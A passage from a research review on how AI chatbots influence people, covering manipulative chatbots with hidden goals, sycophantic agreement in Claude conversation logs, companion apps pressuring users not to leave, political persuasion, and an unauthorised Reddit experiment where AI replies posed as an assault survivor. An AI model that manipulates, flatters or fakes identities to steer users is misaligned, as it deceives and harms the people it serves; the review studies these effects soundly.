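Participants in two of these experiments were told about a conflict of interest, and neither experiment showed that this helped. Investors with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, and they followed its advice as readily as everyone else. The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with "Sponsored" labels, but that difference could be due to chance. Given the published margins of error, the true effect could range from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 12, so the labels may have had a modest benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

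A more detailed warning worked much better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Half the conditions used a plain chat, and the other half added an interface that flagged manipulative replies, highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained which hidden goal it might serve. People with this interface moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal.

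The investors knew that the bank had an interest but not which fund would pay the bank, and the book buyers knew which titles were sponsored but not how the chatbot was selling them. The interface supplied both kinds of information during the conversation, which may be why it worked. However, every chatbot in that experiment was manipulative, so general distrust of chatbots would have counted as a success. Smith and colleagues would need to add an honest chatbot to find out whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

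### Predicting one subject from another

Suppose someone had tried to forecast the health result in the Gemini studies from the finance result alone. The health cards strengthened 58 per cent of views, or odds of 1.36. Multiplying those odds by the finance odds ratio of 4.76 gives 6.5, which corresponds to a forecast of 87 per cent. The actual figure was 59 per cent. Using the finance percentage itself, 49 per cent, would have come closer, but nobody could have known in advance which method to trust.

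That forecast fails even though the model, the procedure and the measure of belief were the same. A cooking game differs from these conversations in much more than subject. Using a game to predict anything about financial advice therefore requires separate evidence linking the two, and predictions about health require their own evidence.

One reply is that a game could still help explain why people yield to an AI, because the mechanism may carry over even when the size of the effect does not. The experiments partly support this. A language model with a goal usually moved people towards that goal, whether the subject was a fund, a book or a policy, so the existence and direction of influence carried over fairly well from one kind of conversation to another.

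The best-supported candidate for a shared mechanism is that AI supplies more information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI changed views on British policies more than champion debaters did. Its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, which suggests that the lead came from this extra information. In a separate experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, though this does not show that information produced the donations.

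A direct test found evidence against that explanation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both support for a petition and whether people signed it on a real website. Telling the models to focus on information raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it increased signatures by 12 points, compared with 13 for other instructions. The mechanism that changed opinions therefore did not explain action, even though both concerned the same petition. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the effects on support and on signing had a correlation of only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so the comparison of instructions is the better evidence.

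The shopping results suggest another mechanism. The models praised sponsored books almost every time, but the best predictors of a sale were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. If it is, a shopping assistant works partly by making the alternatives less attractive, which resembles an AI cook blocking the onions. But a player can still see the onions, while a shopper sees only what the model wrote about each book. An experiment showing that people yield in the kitchen would not reveal whether they yield for the same reason when they cannot see the missing option.

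## Evidence from assistants in ordinary use

In the experiments on funds, e-books and policies, researchers had people talk to a chatbot and usually told it what to promote. This let them measure how well an attempt at influence worked, but not how often people would encounter such attempts outside the experiment. Records of ordinary use help with the second question because people choose when to use an assistant and use it for their own affairs. A large sample of these conversations shows how often a pattern occurs and in what circumstances.

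Chat logs are poor evidence of what caused a person's decision. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her boyfriend treats her badly, gets a firm yes, and replies that she is leaving him. She may have decided before she asked, and nobody can know what she would have done after a more cautious answer. The log also ends with the chat, so it seldom shows whether she left or how she felt about it later, whereas researchers in the four-week trials could question people at the end of the month.

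### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the four researchers. They looked for conversations that could leave people less in charge of their own lives, in any of three ways:

- beliefs: the AI could distort someone's picture of reality, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against them;
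- value judgements: someone lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, for instance whether they are a good person;
- actions: someone hands over choices that depend on their values, for instance by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on all three counts. When it gave a moderate or severe rating, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

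About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe ratings for value judgements and for actions were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

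Rates were higher for personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The 8 per cent isn't comparable with the 0.076 per cent, because the 8 per cent includes moderate ratings and covers all three kinds of distortion.

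An overall rate therefore depends on what people use an assistant for. Suppose 5 per cent of conversations are about relationships, and the rate is 8 per cent in those and 0.5 per cent in all others. The overall rate is then about 0.9 per cent. If the share of conversations about relationships grows to 10 per cent, the overall rate rises to 1.25 per cent with no change in the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users discussed risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models. However, the people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in an AI, and the records aren't enough to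 distinguish these explanations.

### Why potential is not measured harm

Sharma and colleagues compare an assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about an illness. The doctor therefore has the potential to override the patient's wishes, but usually doesn't. Similarly, if two people each let an AI write every message in a difficult romance, one might feel relieved and the other like a fraud, but the AI has the same potential to override the user's wishes in both conversations.

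Signs of actual distortion were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending an AI-drafted message that they later regretted. The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements. They think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant. But regret doesn't prove that the AI made things worse, since the person's own draft might have had just as bad a result.

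In most of these conversations, users themselves asked for verdicts or scripts, and they seldom pushed back against what they got. Where users' beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was the assistant agreeing with something the user already thought, and outright invention was rare. In the cooking game, by contrast, the AI partner steers the player towards a particular outcome. Most of the conversation experiments also measured movement towards a goal that the researchers had chosen. An assistant that agrees with everyone pushes different people in opposite directions, so their average movement towards any one goal could be zero while each of them becomes more extreme. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic AI is the experiment that comes closest to testing the pattern in these records.

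### Classifier errors and rare events

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which covered the three kinds of potential and four risk factors such as vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. This is decent agreement, especially since the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases. But small errors matter much more when the cases being counted are rare.

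The 0.076 per cent comes to about 1,140 conversations, out of the 110,233 that Opus rated. If Opus had wrongly rated 1 per cent of those 110,233 as severe, it would have made about 1,100 mistakes, nearly the whole count. A check on 50 conversations can't rule that out, because at that rate they would contain half an error on average.

Misclassifying cases by one severity level also tends to inflate the rarer category. Suppose there were 6,000 moderate cases and 1,000 severe ones, and the model put one in ten of each in the other group. It would count 600 moderate cases as severe and only 100 severe cases as moderate, giving a total of 1,500 severe cases instead of 1,000.

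Other errors make the measured rate too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first model discarded about 12 per cent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. If it discarded the same share of severe cases in the main study, the rate should be 0.086 per cent instead of 0.076. The error bars on the published rates cover only sampling error, which is about 0.004 percentage points either way, so they leave out most of the uncertainty.

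The researchers had only a handful of clear examples for testing the classifiers that detect actual distortion. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. The small number of flags does rule out a high false-alarm rate as a share of all conversations, but it doesn't show that most of the few hundred flags were correct.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The order of magnitude is more reliable, and so is the contrast between relationships and software, because errors could create that contrast only if they differed greatly between the two topics.

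### How many conversations it takes to see one case

A study with 30 participants has little chance of meeting anything this rare. If an event has probability *p* in each conversation, and conversations are independent, then:

*chance of seeing no case in n conversations = (1 − p)ⁿ*

At a rate of one in 1,000, 30 conversations have a 97 per cent chance of containing no case. Even at a rate of 9.5 per cent, they would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing none. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives a quick approximation of that upper limit, in this example 10 per cent. So if 30 people try an AI partner and nobody comes to harm, theharm could still affect nearly one person in ten.

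Seeing a case is also much easier than measuring a rate or comparing two systems:

| Aim, for an event in one of every 1,000 conversations | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one case | About 3,000 |
| An 80% chance of detecting that a new version doubles the rate | About 23,500 with each version |
| An estimate within a tenth of the true rate, 95% of the time | About 384,000 |

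Even these numbers are too low if the same people supply many of the conversations, just as 30 games from ten people counted as fewer than 30 independent games. The conversations also have to be of the right kind. A sample of 3,000 cooking games would contain no false beliefs about a government plot, because the partner can't talk, and 3,000 conversations about index funds would contain very few.

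We also can't work out the share of people affected from the rate per conversation alone. Suppose each user has 300 conversations a year and 0.076 per cent of all conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs. If those conversations were spread among users at random, about 20 per cent of users would have at least one in a year. If each person affected had ten, only about 2 per cent of users would be affected. Sharma and colleagues didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so either pattern would fit their data.

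### What a thumbs-up measures

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs that users regretted their actions got a much smaller share than average.

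This makes sense if people rate what they can see. Someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has just had a false belief confirmed may feel understood. Approval is therefore a poor way to detect distorted beliefs. The ratings don't show that people prefer to be misled, because only some users leave them and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. They may have liked the warmth of the conversation despite its content. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject, so it can't be fully explained by programmers giving more thumbs-down because code visibly fails.

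The ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of such preferences using a preference model, a program that scores possible replies in place of human raters during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over someone's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that scored highest. These replies took over about as often as replies picked at random, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour on these artificial prompts.

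### When users say goodbye to a companion app

Outside researchers rarely get access to a company's logs, but they can use its product and record what it does. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this with six apps that offer AI friends, partners or emotional support. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional pressure to stay.

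| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's best-known figure, 37.4 per cent, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31.2 per cent. Both averages give each app equal weight regardless of how many people use it, so neither is the share of real goodbyes that apps respond to with pressure.

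The replies also vary widely in force. About a third of the manipulative ones suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. About 13 per cent described physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm. If manipulation means only attempts to bypass a person's reasoning, the second group might count, but not all of the first.

The audit measures propensity, meaning how often the apps answer a goodbye with emotional pressure to stay. Exposure also depends on how often people say goodbye instead of just closing the app. In real conversations from three other sources, the researchers found that users said goodbye in 11.5 per cent of conversations on Flourish, 11.8 per cent in an earlier week-long study and 23.2 per cent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the five audited apps say goodbye about as often, and get the audited replies, between 4 and 9 per cent of their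 conversations would include this pressure. That is a rough guess, since none of the goodbye rates comes from those apps.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works in experiments with paid participants and their own chatbot. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics copied from the apps, chosen at random. All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective was a hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the neutral farewell.

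The researchers describe this as up to a 14-fold increase in engagement. The multiple is large because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the hook added a little over three messages and less than a minute and a half. Among 250 people who kept writing after one of the tactics, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so some of the messages counted as engagement were attempts to end the conversation.

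In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. People evidently don't need a long relationship with a chatbot to be curious about what it has to say. But neither group had much of a relationship with the chatbot, so the result doesn't show how someone would respond to a companion they had talked to every night for six months.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 74 after the reply about grabbing the user's arm, 43 after the hook and 46 after a neutral farewell. The hook, which held people longest, seemed to put them off no more than an ordinary goodbye, at least when they were only imagining using the app.

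The audit tested real apps with a simulated user, and the people in the experiments used a simulated app, so nobody in the study observed a regular user of Talkie or Replika trying to leave. Multiplying the two results would give an estimate of how much extra time the apps gain, but checking it would require the companies' records or a field experiment with consenting users.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

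Political campaigns have long had to deal with exposure, because most people ignore most of what campaigns send them. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps. A person must first receive a message and only then can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this to AI. In its simplest form:

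*effect across the population = share who engage × effect on those who engage*

If a chatbot raises support for a policy by 4 percentage points among the people who talk to it, and 2 per cent of the population talk to it, support across the population rises by 0.08 points. In a laboratory study, the share who engage is 100 per cent by design, as it is in a cooking game, where every participant has to play with the partner.

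Chen and colleagues measured the second step in two experiments with 10,417 people recruited through Prolific. In the first, some people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy, and a control group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 points. Whether the chatbot said it was an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

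Five weeks later, about 5 of the 13 points remained. On a finer measure, the average of people's agreement with three related statements, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 on a five-point scale, so more than half lasted. The first measure counts only people who end up agreeing, so a shift from strong to mild opposition doesn't change it. About a third of the participants didn't answer the later survey. In the second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign ads.

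### What it costs to persuade someone

For the first step, the researchers tried to get members of the public to talk to a political chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, first offering no reward and then $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the cost of paying people on Prolific. For comparison, they used YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
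|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement, no reward | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement, $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost of one view or conversation divided by the chance that it changes someone's mind. For the unrewarded advertisement, that is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. The researchers count each person persuaded as a vote gained, although someone can agree with a policy without voting for a candidate who supports it.

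The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1 per cent of its survey-experiment effect in real life, where viewers are half listening. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and they chose it because campaigns usually have tiny effects. The median estimate was 14 per cent, at which the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. The advertisement becomes cheaper than every chatbot option once it keeps more than about 2 per cent of its effect.

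The chatbot's measured effect should probably be reduced too. People recruited through Prolific engaged more with it than people who came through Meta. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, an article about the study on the news site PsyPost, adds that taking part in research may have made the AI seem more neutral than it would elsewhere. If the chatbot's effect were halved, its cost would double to between $96 and $147. The figures therefore show which assumptions matter, but they don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade people.

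The response to the advertisements is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on expert guesses. Of the 8,253 people the $1 offer reached, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the lasting effect on those 73 people were 5 points, the average effect across everyone who saw the offer would be 0.044 points, slightly less than the 0.05 points assumed for showing people the video.

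Of the two steps, better models change only how much a conversation persuades people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 19,145 people and seven newer models. On immigration, the four models in the first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement, so chatbots now persuade people more than advertisements do when people have to pay attention. If the lasting effect also grew by half, from 5 to 7.5 points, the unrewarded Meta campaign would cost $49 per person persuaded instead of $74. But the participants again had no choice about the conversation, and the experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards. The results give no reason to expect more than 0.9 per cent of people to respond to the offer.

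### Users who come to the assistant themselves

A campaign has to pay for people's attention, but a company that wanted its assistant to favour one side would already have its users' attention. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries. Many users come back daily.

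Suppose half of all adults use an assistant, and a fifth of those ask it about a particular policy in a given month. Then 10 per cent of adults discuss the policy with an assistant that month. If every conversation shifted support by 4 points in the same direction, support across the population would change by 0.4 points. This is five times the 0.08 points in the earlier example, and it requires no spending on advertisements.

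If the assistant pushed in only one of every 100 such conversations, the effect would fall to 0.004 points. A change in an assistant's behaviour matters more when the assistant has many users, but the number of users is not evidence that its behaviour has changed.

People who choose to ask an assistant may also respond differently from people a researcher assigns to a conversation. Someone who asks how to vote may be undecided and easy to persuade, or may only want support for a decision they have already made. The average effect in an experiment on volunteers includes many people who would never have asked.

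In the Claude records, potential for distortion was more common among users who seemed vulnerable or dependent on the AI, and so were signs that it had led to actual distortion. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that exposure and susceptibility may go together. If such people also use assistants more, multiplying average exposure by average effect gives too low an estimate of total influence. Suppose 95 per cent of users have one relevant conversation a month, which shifts them by 0.1 points, and the other 5 per cent have 20, each of which shifts them by 0.5 points. The average user has 1.95 conversations, and the average shift per conversation across users is 0.12 points. Multiplying these gives about 0.23 points a month. Adding up the two groups separately gives about 0.6 points, more than two and a half times as much, and most of it comes from the 5 per cent.

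## Designing a study that tests transfer

Researchers can rarely tell from chat records what caused a person's decision, and a game shows only what caused decisions within the game. To find out whether a game's result holds for an AI assistant, they have to measure the same kind of influence in the game and in people's conversations with the assistant. Economists have run similar tests on games about generosity and trust.

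### The same people inside and outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week. In the first session, people rated how often they had done things like giving money to a stranger. In the second, they played seven short games for real money. In one game, a player decided how to split £10 with someone who had no say. In the third session, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. On the way out, each person encountered one of five situations that the researchers had staged unannounced.

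| Request | People | Helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The games hardly predicted how people behaved outside the lab. Only one of 48 correlations between game decisions and that behaviour was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The version published in 2019 has 40 correlations, and LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Yet people were fairly consistent from one game to another, so the games measured something about them.

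The study had 363 participants, but each person met only one situation and some game roles went to only half the players, so each correlation was based on fewer people. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that correlations in earlier studies averaged 0.14 and that 39.7 per cent were significant. A sample of 50 would detect a true correlation of 0.14 only about one time in six, and detecting it reliably would take about 400 people. The results are therefore compatible with a weak link, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation between people, so it is little use for predicting what anyone will do.

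A game can predict better if it resembles the real decision. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had students split €5 with another student, and a few days later a charity collector approached them on campus. The correlation between the two decisions was 0.21. It stayed about the same when the money in the game went to a charity, rose to about 0.58 when players also had to earn the money first, and reached 0.65 when they handed their donation to a collector in person. None of these changes made the game better at predicting who would look into volunteering. A control group that skipped the games donated similar amounts on campus, so playing had not noticeably changed later behavior. A study of AI influence also needs a control group like this to check whether the game itself affects what people do later.

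Some of the weak correlations also come from noise, since one decision on one day is a poor measure of a person. The standard correction is:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game measure × reliability of the outside measure)*

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.3, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.15. Averaging seven plays of the game and 14 days of behaviour would raise the reliabilities to 0.75 and 0.86, and the observed correlation to 0.40. In a second 2023 paper, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez collected data on this schedule and found that averaging more of the data made the games much better predictors of behaviour.

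### Predicting a person or predicting an effect

These economists tested whether people who are generous in a game are also generous outside it. Someone studying AI influence usually wants to know instead whether a tactic that influences players also influences users on average. If an AI's suggestion shifts everyone by 5 points in the game and by 5 points outside it, the effect transfers perfectly, even though the game results can't be used to identify who is easiest to influence.

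*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) gives a real example in which people saw a large letter made up of small ones. They recognised the large letter faster than the small ones, by a similar average amount in two sessions three weeks apart. But the reliability of each person's advantage was zero, so the people with the biggest advantage in the first session did not consistently have the biggest one in the second.

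Treatment effects seem to transfer better than individual differences do. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) reanalysed experiments that social scientists had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field. Treatments with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field (the rank correlation was 0.73), though the sizes could still differ.

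Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did not vary a tactic, so their result is weak evidence against games that test an AI's tactics. Their study is worth copying in two ways: they tested the same people in both settings, and they reported every comparison, including null results.

### Writing down the prediction

A researcher who chooses the real-world comparison after seeing the results can explain away any failure. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) describe how a game's defenders can say it was never meant to predict some behaviour if it doesn't, and can find an analogy to explain why if it does. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 linked such games to behaviour outside the laboratory, in areas as different as tipping, tax and military action.

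A transfer test can avoid this problem if the researchers do the following in order:

1. Name the target users, the outcome and the length of use.
2. Write down what the game predicts about that outcome, and which results would count against the prediction.
3. Define the influence tactic precisely enough to use it unchanged in every setting.
4. Test it in the game, in a conversation and in everyday use by people who have agreed to take part.
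5. Publish all the comparisons.

Suppose the tactic is to make one option easier to choose by preparing it in advance, without arguing for it. The target users are adults who plan their monthly budget with an assistant, and the outcome is the percentage of their spare money they save that month.

| Setting | With the tactic | Without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking game | The AI puts a plate beside the player | The plate stays at the dispenser | Share of soups the player serves |
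| Conversation | The assistant fills in a savings figure for a £10 bonus | It leaves the figure blank | Share of the bonus saved for a month |
| Consented use | The assistant fills in a savings figure in the user's own budget | It leaves the figure blank | Share of spare money saved |

The researchers should recruit budget planners for all three settings and assign them at random, so that any difference between settings isn't due to different kinds of people. They should also script the tactic, because if the assistant were free to praise saving as well, a larger effect in conversation might come from the praise rather than the tactic. A scripted study can measure how well the tactic works, but not how likely the assistant is to use it on its own.

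The conversation makes a failure to transfer easier to interpret. If the effect appears in the game but not in the conversation, the change of task is a likely reason. If it appears in the conversation but not in everyday use, the researchers should look first at the larger sums and longer period.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the game raises the share of soups that players serve by half a standard deviation. If the share of money saved has a standard deviation of 20 points, the game predicts a rise of 10 points in everyday use. The researchers also decide in advance that they care about any effect of at least 2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, which for each group comes to:

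*people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect in standard deviations)²*

| True effect on savings | In standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 points | 0.72 | 30 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 63 |
| 4 points | 0.2 | 392 |
| 2 points | 0.1 | About 1,570 |

With 30 people per group, the study would detect a 2-point effect only about 7 per cent of the time. An estimate would have to reach about 10 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the effect at least fivefold. About one in seven of these results would point in the wrong direction.

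Noise in the outcome raises the required sample size further. If people report their savings from memory, and their errors vary as much as their real savings do, the standard deviation rises from 20 to 28 points. Detecting a 2-point effect then takes about 3,140 people per group. Using bank records and measuring each person's savings before the trial could lower that number. For example, if savings in one month have a correlation of 0.7 with savings in the next, adjusting for the earlier month cuts the required sample from 1,570 people per group to about 800.

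Suppose the study finds the predicted effect of half a standard deviation in the game, with 63 people per group, and an effect of 2 points in everyday use, with 1,570 per group. The margin of error in everyday use is about 1.4 points either way, so the effect has the same direction as in the game but is smaller than the predicted 10 points. The game therefore overstated the effect, but its estimate has a margin of error equivalent to 7 points, so the study can't establish whether it did so slightly or many times over.

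A test of transfer should estimate the difference between the effect in the game and the effect in everyday use, with a margin of error for that difference. Comparing which results were significant would be a mistake, because a significant effect in the game and a non-significant one in everyday use may be the same size if the everyday-use group was too small.

### Does the game rank AI systems correctly?

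A toy game that ranks assistants correctly from least to most influential may be enough for a developer choosing between them, even if it doesn't show how large the effects are. To test whether a game does this, researchers would have the same five language models play it and advise consenting users, then compare the two rankings.

Five systems can be ranked in 120 different orders, so a game that measured nothing relevant would match the true order by chance once in 120 tries on average. It would come within one swap of neighbouring systems about 4 per cent of the time, and within two swaps about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand how many swaps they will accept. Three systems are too few for a convincing test, because even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

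These odds depend on the number of systems, and adding users doesn't improve them. But with too few users, the measured ranking is unreliable. If two assistants' true effects differ by 2 points and 30 people use each, the more influential one will rank higher only about 65 per cent of the time, and ranking five assistants perfectly requires getting all four neighbouring pairs in the right order. With 1,570 users per assistant, a pair will be in the right order more than 99 per cent of the time, but a study of five assistants would then need 7,850 people.

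The rankings could also match because newer models are better at both the game and giving advice. In that case, sorting the five models by release date would predict the order as well as the game does. The game is worth running only if it predicts the order better than a simple rule like that.

### When simulated participants help

A language model was a poor stand-in for people in the cooking game, so a study that simulates users with language models to avoid recruiting thousands of people also needs to test whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

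Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, ran one of the most demanding tests of transfer so far. They started with a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. They gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture of instructions that best fit a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested that mixture on variants of the game they hadn't used for fitting.

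Months later, they defined 883,320 new games, some cooperative and some competitive, and had 4,500 people play a random 1,500 of them. In the average game, the simulated players gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the instructions. The simulated players also predicted those choices better than standard game theory did.

Manning and Horton also tried instructions with no relevant theory behind them, such as playing as a historical figure or a Myers-Briggs personality type. These could match people in one version of the game but failed in others. For example, they explain that an instruction to offer between $6 and $9 at random might reproduce how people share $20, but it makes no sense when they have $5 to share. Fitting the instruction on half of the $20 data and testing it on the other half would not reveal this problem, because the instruction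 would fit both halves, so the test has to use a different game.

Studies of influence can easily make the same mistake. If a researcher prompts simulated users to be trusting and dislike conflict, and they then accept the assistant's savings figure, the result mostly reflects the instruction. Simulating 10,000 users would make the average more precise without adding any evidence about people.

Simulated users are more helpful before the trial with people. Researchers can use them to find confusing questions, catch scripts that break after an unexpected reply, and choose which of 50 wordings to test first. To predict the result for savings, researchers should fit the simulation to the game, check it against the conversation with people, and record its forecast before everyday use begins. That last check is still necessary despite Manning and Horton's success. Their random sample supports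 conclusions about the 883,320 games it came from, but none of those games involved months of advice about a person's own money.

### An experiment nobody agreed to

Volunteers know that someone is watching, so researchers could instead study people without telling them. A team at the University of Zurich did this from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. As Willison (2025) describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies that a person had reviewed.

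A moderator told Retraction Watch that the AI claimed to be a Black man in one reply and a survivor of sexual assault in another (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). BGR reports that the AI also tailored its arguments to users' posting histories. According to iAfrica, the team's instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

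The researchers argued that the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and could help online communities protect people from malicious uses of AI, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The forum's moderators objected that nobody had asked them or the users, and filed a complaint with the university. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. That method can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind, so the Zurich team gained some realism by experimenting on the live forum.

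But the study lost much of that gain. A draft of the paper reported that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, judged by how often users marked their view as changed. If a user gave way to a "survivor", the false identity may have mattered more than the argument, so the figure is a poor guide to how persuasive an assistant would be without an invented life story. The team then decided not to publish, so other researchers have no finished study to check. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

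Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also deceived people, since the assistant who asked to borrow a phone didn't need one. But their participants had agreed to take part in research, an ethics committee had approved the procedures, and the most anyone lost was a few minutes or a few pounds. The charities also received the money participants donated. The Reddit users hadn't agreed to take part, and the AI was trying to change opinions they cared about.

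### Ways to test real use with consent

In an opt-in trial, the researchers could tell budget planners that the assistant will sometimes present options in ways that may steer them over the next three months, but not tell them when. Participants would know the kind of risk they were accepting, and most would probably stop thinking about it after a few days. They could leave at any time. Afterwards, the researchers would show each person which figures the assistant had filled in and why.

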